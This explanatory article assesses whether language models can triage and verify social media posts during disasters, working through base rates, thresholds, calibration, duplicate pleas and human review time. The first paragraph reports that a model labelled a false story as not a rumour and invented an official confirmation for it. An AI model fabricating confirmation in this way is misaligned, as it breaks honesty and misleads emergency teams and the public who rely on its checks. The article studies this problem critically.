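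Models can also check claims, but how well they do so depends on the evidence they have. *CANDY* (2025) tests fact-checking on about 20,000 Chinese news items, of which 1,229 concern disasters. In one example, a model classifies a false story as not a rumour and invents official confirmation for it. The model used to label *MASH* had no knowledge of events after August 2024, while the posts date from September to November, so it could not reliably check them by itself.

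Giving a model evidence helps it identify false reports. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) gave a model evidence about posts on a hurricane and a wildfire and had it list the false claims. Three people checked 600 of the listed claims, and the accuracy was 0.98 for the hurricane and 0.99 for the wildfire, so nearly all the claims on the list were false. The check did not measure how many false claims the model missed, or how well it would work in the first hour of a flood, when nobody has yet published evidence about a particular house.

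A model can at least compare a post with what is known about the disaster as a whole. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) gave a model tweets about six earthquakes, together with official estimates of shaking, deaths and losses. The model rated each tweet's plausibility from 1 to 5.

Judging reports by their plausibility can lead to rejecting true ones and accepting false ones. During the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a high-rise collapsed in Bangkok although the city had little other structural damage. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their method might have rated a report of the collapse as implausible. The false pleas from Wajima would probably have passed, because collapsed houses are expected after a severe earthquake.

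### Ten thousand urgent posts in a million

Even if every post were true, most would not be urgent. Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts about a flood and 1% of them, or 10,000, are urgent requests for help. Suppose also that a system finds 70% of the urgent posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- It flags 7,000 urgent posts (70% of 10,000).
- It misses the other 3,000.
- It also flags 19,800 posts that are not urgent (2% of 990,000).

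The team therefore receives 26,800 flagged posts, of which only 26% are urgent. The false alarm rate is low, but it applies to a group 99 times as large. If p is the share of posts that are urgent, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

A recall of 70% is realistic, since GPT-4o misclassified 24% of HumAID's requests as relief efforts. The share of urgent posts varies a lot between disasters. In the data that Ativo and colleagues used, requests make up 38 of 4,384 training tweets for Hurricane Florence (0.9%) and 498 of 5,094 for Hurricane Maria (9.8%). With the same recall and false alarm rate, the hypothetical system would have a precision of 23% on Florence and 79% on Maria. A live feed would probably contain an even smaller share of requests, because HumAID's creators had already filtered out many irrelevant tweets.

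Most classifiers score each post and flag those above a threshold, which the team can adjust. The middle row below shows the system just described, and the other two rows show what it might do at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Posts flagged | Urgent posts found | Urgent posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.3% | 6,970 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 57% |
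| Middle | 70% | 2% | 26,800 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 26% |
| Low | 90% | 10% | 108,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 6 false alarms for each extra urgent post found, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 40.

Whether 40 is too many depends on what the team does with a flagged post. If a missed request is m times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act on a post when its probability of being urgent is above 1/(1 + m). A team willing to read 40 useless posts to find one real request should read any post above 1/41, or 2.4%. A wasted boat trip is much worse than a wasted read. If the team would accept only two wasted trips for each real rescue, it should send a boat when the probability is above 1/3. A typical flagged post at the middle threshold has a 26% probability of being urgent, so the team should read it but not send a boat without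 more evidence.

### What a confidence of 90% should mean

These rules work only if the probabilities are accurate. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

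Suppose a model labels 100 posts with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, and labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average weighted by the number of posts, is 0.20.

Ativo and colleagues measured the calibration of the small models they trained on HumAID tweets. An ordinary BERTweet classifier trained on 50 labelled examples per category had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.256, while another training method reached 0.057 with 25 examples per category. The most accurate method was not always the best calibrated. With five examples per category, the method that relied most on GPT-4o's labels had by far the highest F1, but its ECE was 0.174, compared with 0.127 for another method. They do not report an ECE for GPT-4o itself.

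A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. If 1% of posts are urgent, a program that gives every post a 1% chance of being urgent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to decide which post to read first.

Language models prompted to state their confidence tend to overstate it. Douglas and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to rate its confidence in each plausibility rating from 0 to 100. They ran each tweet three times and averaged the scores, which ranged from about 20 to 100. A large share were exactly 100, so a team could not use the score to choose among those tweets. The score measures confidence in the plausibility rating, so a tweet rated implausible can also have a high score. Because the researchers had no labels for which tweets were true, they could not test whether high-confidence ratings were accurate.

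A team can correct a model's confidence scores by labelling a sample of posts and recording how often the model is right at each score. If it is right on 60% of the posts where it reports 90% confidence, the team should treat a score of 90% as 60%. But the correction may not carry over to the next disaster. In the invented system, a flag was right 79% of the time for Maria and 23% for Florence, although the system had not changed. Zhou and Zhan saw a similar drift with real detectors. Thresholds that flagged at most 5% of human posts in one set of disasters flagged between 1.4% and 6.7% in another.

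### Copies that look like witnesses

Several posts about the same trapped family are stronger evidence than one if different people saw the house. If three posts each have a 50% chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is 12.5% when they are independent, but 50% when two are copies of the first.

After the Noto earthquake, many accounts on X posted duplicates of rescue requests, apparently to attract views. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites an estimate by University of Tokyo researchers that about 90% of the users who posted duplicates did not normally use Japanese. Julian Ryall reported in the *South China Morning Post* that well-meaning users also passed on false pleas, which made them seem legitimate.

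A system should therefore count a group of copies as a single report. Matching the wording will miss copies that someone has reworded or translated, and a language model can now do either in seconds. Comparing the address and the details would catch more of these copies, but it would also merge independent reports from two neighbours about the same collapsed house.

D-SUMM automatically marks a report as possibly false if another post contradicts it. It found contradictions for 254 of the 1,091 rescue requests, but NICT estimated that only 104 requests were false. By that estimate, at least 150 of the contradicted requests were not false. If a system had deleted all 254, anyone could have removed a real request from the map by replying that it was a hoax.

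People also keep reposting pleas for help after the emergency has ended. If a neighbour rescues a family at noon, copies of the original plea may keep appearing until evening. A program that uses the time of the latest copy would show each one as a new request, so it needs the time of the first post and, if possible, a reply from the person who wrote it.

### People who do not post

The worst-hit people may be unable to post. The Noto earthquake cut power and damaged transmission lines, which put mobile base stations out of action for long periods. About half of the organisations in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications interviews had network damage. In Jamaica, power cuts kept some people from posting during Hurricane Melissa, and fake and misrepresented videos appeared in their place on some platforms, according to EBU's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact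 of Hurricane Melissa*. The share of false posts rises when fewer people can post real ones.

Others post in places the system cannot access. In the Japanese survey, people in the affected area were less likely than people nationwide to have seen uncertain information on X, and more likely to have seen it on LINE, a messaging app. A crisis map built only from public posts on X would miss a request for help sent in a family's LINE group.

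X has also become harder to use because it ended free access to its data in 2023, after most of the datasets in this field had been created. Rangaraj and colleagues found that most of the 46 studies they reviewed focused on Twitter or X, and that researchers' choices of data and methods limited how useful the results were in practice. A small relief group repeating the work must now pay for the posts, ask people to send reports directly, or use another platform with different users. Douglas and colleagues expect their method to work on other platforms, but they tested it only on old tweets.

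### Trials and live use

Few of the language model systems that sort or map posts seem to have guided a disaster response. Researchers at Texas A&M University have trained a model that sorts posts by type of event, whether they are informative, and the kind of humanitarian information they contain. The university's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (November 2026) describes plans for an AI agent that emergency managers could talk to during a disaster. The system is still under development and has not been used in an active disaster.

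In *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write separate reports for audiences such as the press, police, ambulance services and firefighters. Experts in the field judged the reports favourably, but the reports were based on posts from the HumAID dataset, so nobody had to act on them.

Liu and Zhuang, in *One-Stop and Low-Barrier*, showed their mapping tool to people who might use it. A volunteer pastes posts into a web page, a GPT model extracts the locations, and Google Maps supplies the coordinates. They tested it on 942 tweets and compared the pins with locations that people had extracted:

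| Model | Time | Pins on the map | Pins that matched | Share of pins | Share of all 942 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 minutes | 874 | 782 | 89.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16 minutes | 904 | 863 | 95.5% | 91.6% |

Liu and Zhuang report the share of pins that matched, which leaves out tweets for which the tool produced no pin. The last column counts those tweets as failures, which is fair only if every tweet named a place. Liu and Zhuang do not explain how close a pin had to be to count as a match.

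Liu and Zhuang also interviewed two emergency response experts and had 11 volunteers try the tool after a two-minute video. All the volunteers learned it quickly. The experts liked its simplicity, because most of their volunteers have no training in computing or mapping. The paper reports that 83.3% of the volunteers who tried the tool strongly intended to use it in future, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, although 10 out of 12 does. A stated intention after a short trial is also weak evidence that people would use the tool in a flood, or that it would help them.

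D-SUMM has been tried more extensively in real disasters. It was open to the public as a trial from 2016 until March 2024, a period that included the Noto earthquake. The published figures cover what it detected in that earthquake, but not whether any rescuer relied on it.

Watch Duty, an American app that maps wildfires, relies on people to vet its reports. Aoun Angueira (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions* that more than 2.5 million people used it during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. About two dozen staff and more than 100 volunteers followed emergency radio, aircraft reports and messages from local agencies, and checked the information before publishing it. One Altadena resident left home earlier because of the app, and the fire later destroyed the house. Watch Duty now has about 300 volunteers and began covering floods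 in June 2026.

The app is evidence that people can vet reports during a disaster, but weaker evidence that they do it without mistakes, since the article gives no error rate. Its volunteers also have an easier task than someone reading a million posts, because emergency radio is mostly about emergencies and urgent messages are far less rare there. The app's founder, John Mills, had relied on volunteers who posted radio updates on social media, and found that misinformation and unrelated posts could bury the urgent ones. However, radio traffic mostly covers incidents that responders already know about, and a call for help from a family that cannot reach 911 may appear only on social media.

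### What reviewers can check in time

Unlike the tested models, a reviewer can phone the person who posted, ask a neighbour or look at a camera. They can also notice that a plea matches one from an earlier disaster, or recognise that "the old bridge" is in their own town. Watch Duty's volunteers combine radio, cameras, satellites, official announcements and reports from users, so to mislead them, a false post would have to agree with sources that its author does not control. A language model with access to the same sources could do some of this comparison and show the reviewer the passages that agree or conflict.

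Time is the main limit on human checking. If a person needs 20 seconds to read a flagged post and decide whether it is urgent, the 26,800 posts at the middle threshold would take 149 hours, and the 108,000 at the low threshold would take 600. At the peak rate during Hurricane Sandy, a million posts would arrive in just over an hour. Keeping up with the middle threshold would then take more than 140 people reading without a break, about as many as Watch Duty had for all of the Los Angeles fires.

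Reading posts is enough to remove those that are not urgent, but not to identify false pleas. If 10% of the 7,000 apparently urgent posts were false, as NICT estimated for Noto, 700 false pleas would remain. Checking all 7,000 by phone, at five minutes each, would take another 583 hours. Merging posts about the same house first could cut this time a great deal, and the team could call about the most dangerous cases first. It would still have to decide when to send a crew if nobody answers, since a person on a roof may have a flat phone battery.

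Reviewers' limited attention can also cause errors. At the middle threshold, about three of every four posts on the reviewer's screen are false alarms, and someone who has rejected hundreds of them may reject a real plea out of habit. At a high threshold, a reviewer who usually finds the system right may stop checking. Liu and Zhuang warn that the stress of mapping messages by hand may harm volunteers' mental health, which is one reason they want to automate the work. They did not measure this stress or whether checking a model's output is less stressful.

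Reviewers who see only flagged posts cannot find the 3,000 urgent posts the system missed. Only about one in 324 of the 973,200 unflagged posts is urgent. A team could estimate the number missed by reading a random 1,000 unflagged posts, but this would take five and a half hours and turn up about three urgent ones. Finding three would be consistent with anything from about 600 to 8,500 missed posts, or a recall between 45% and 92%. Narrowing that range would require reading many thousands more while the flagged posts waited for review.
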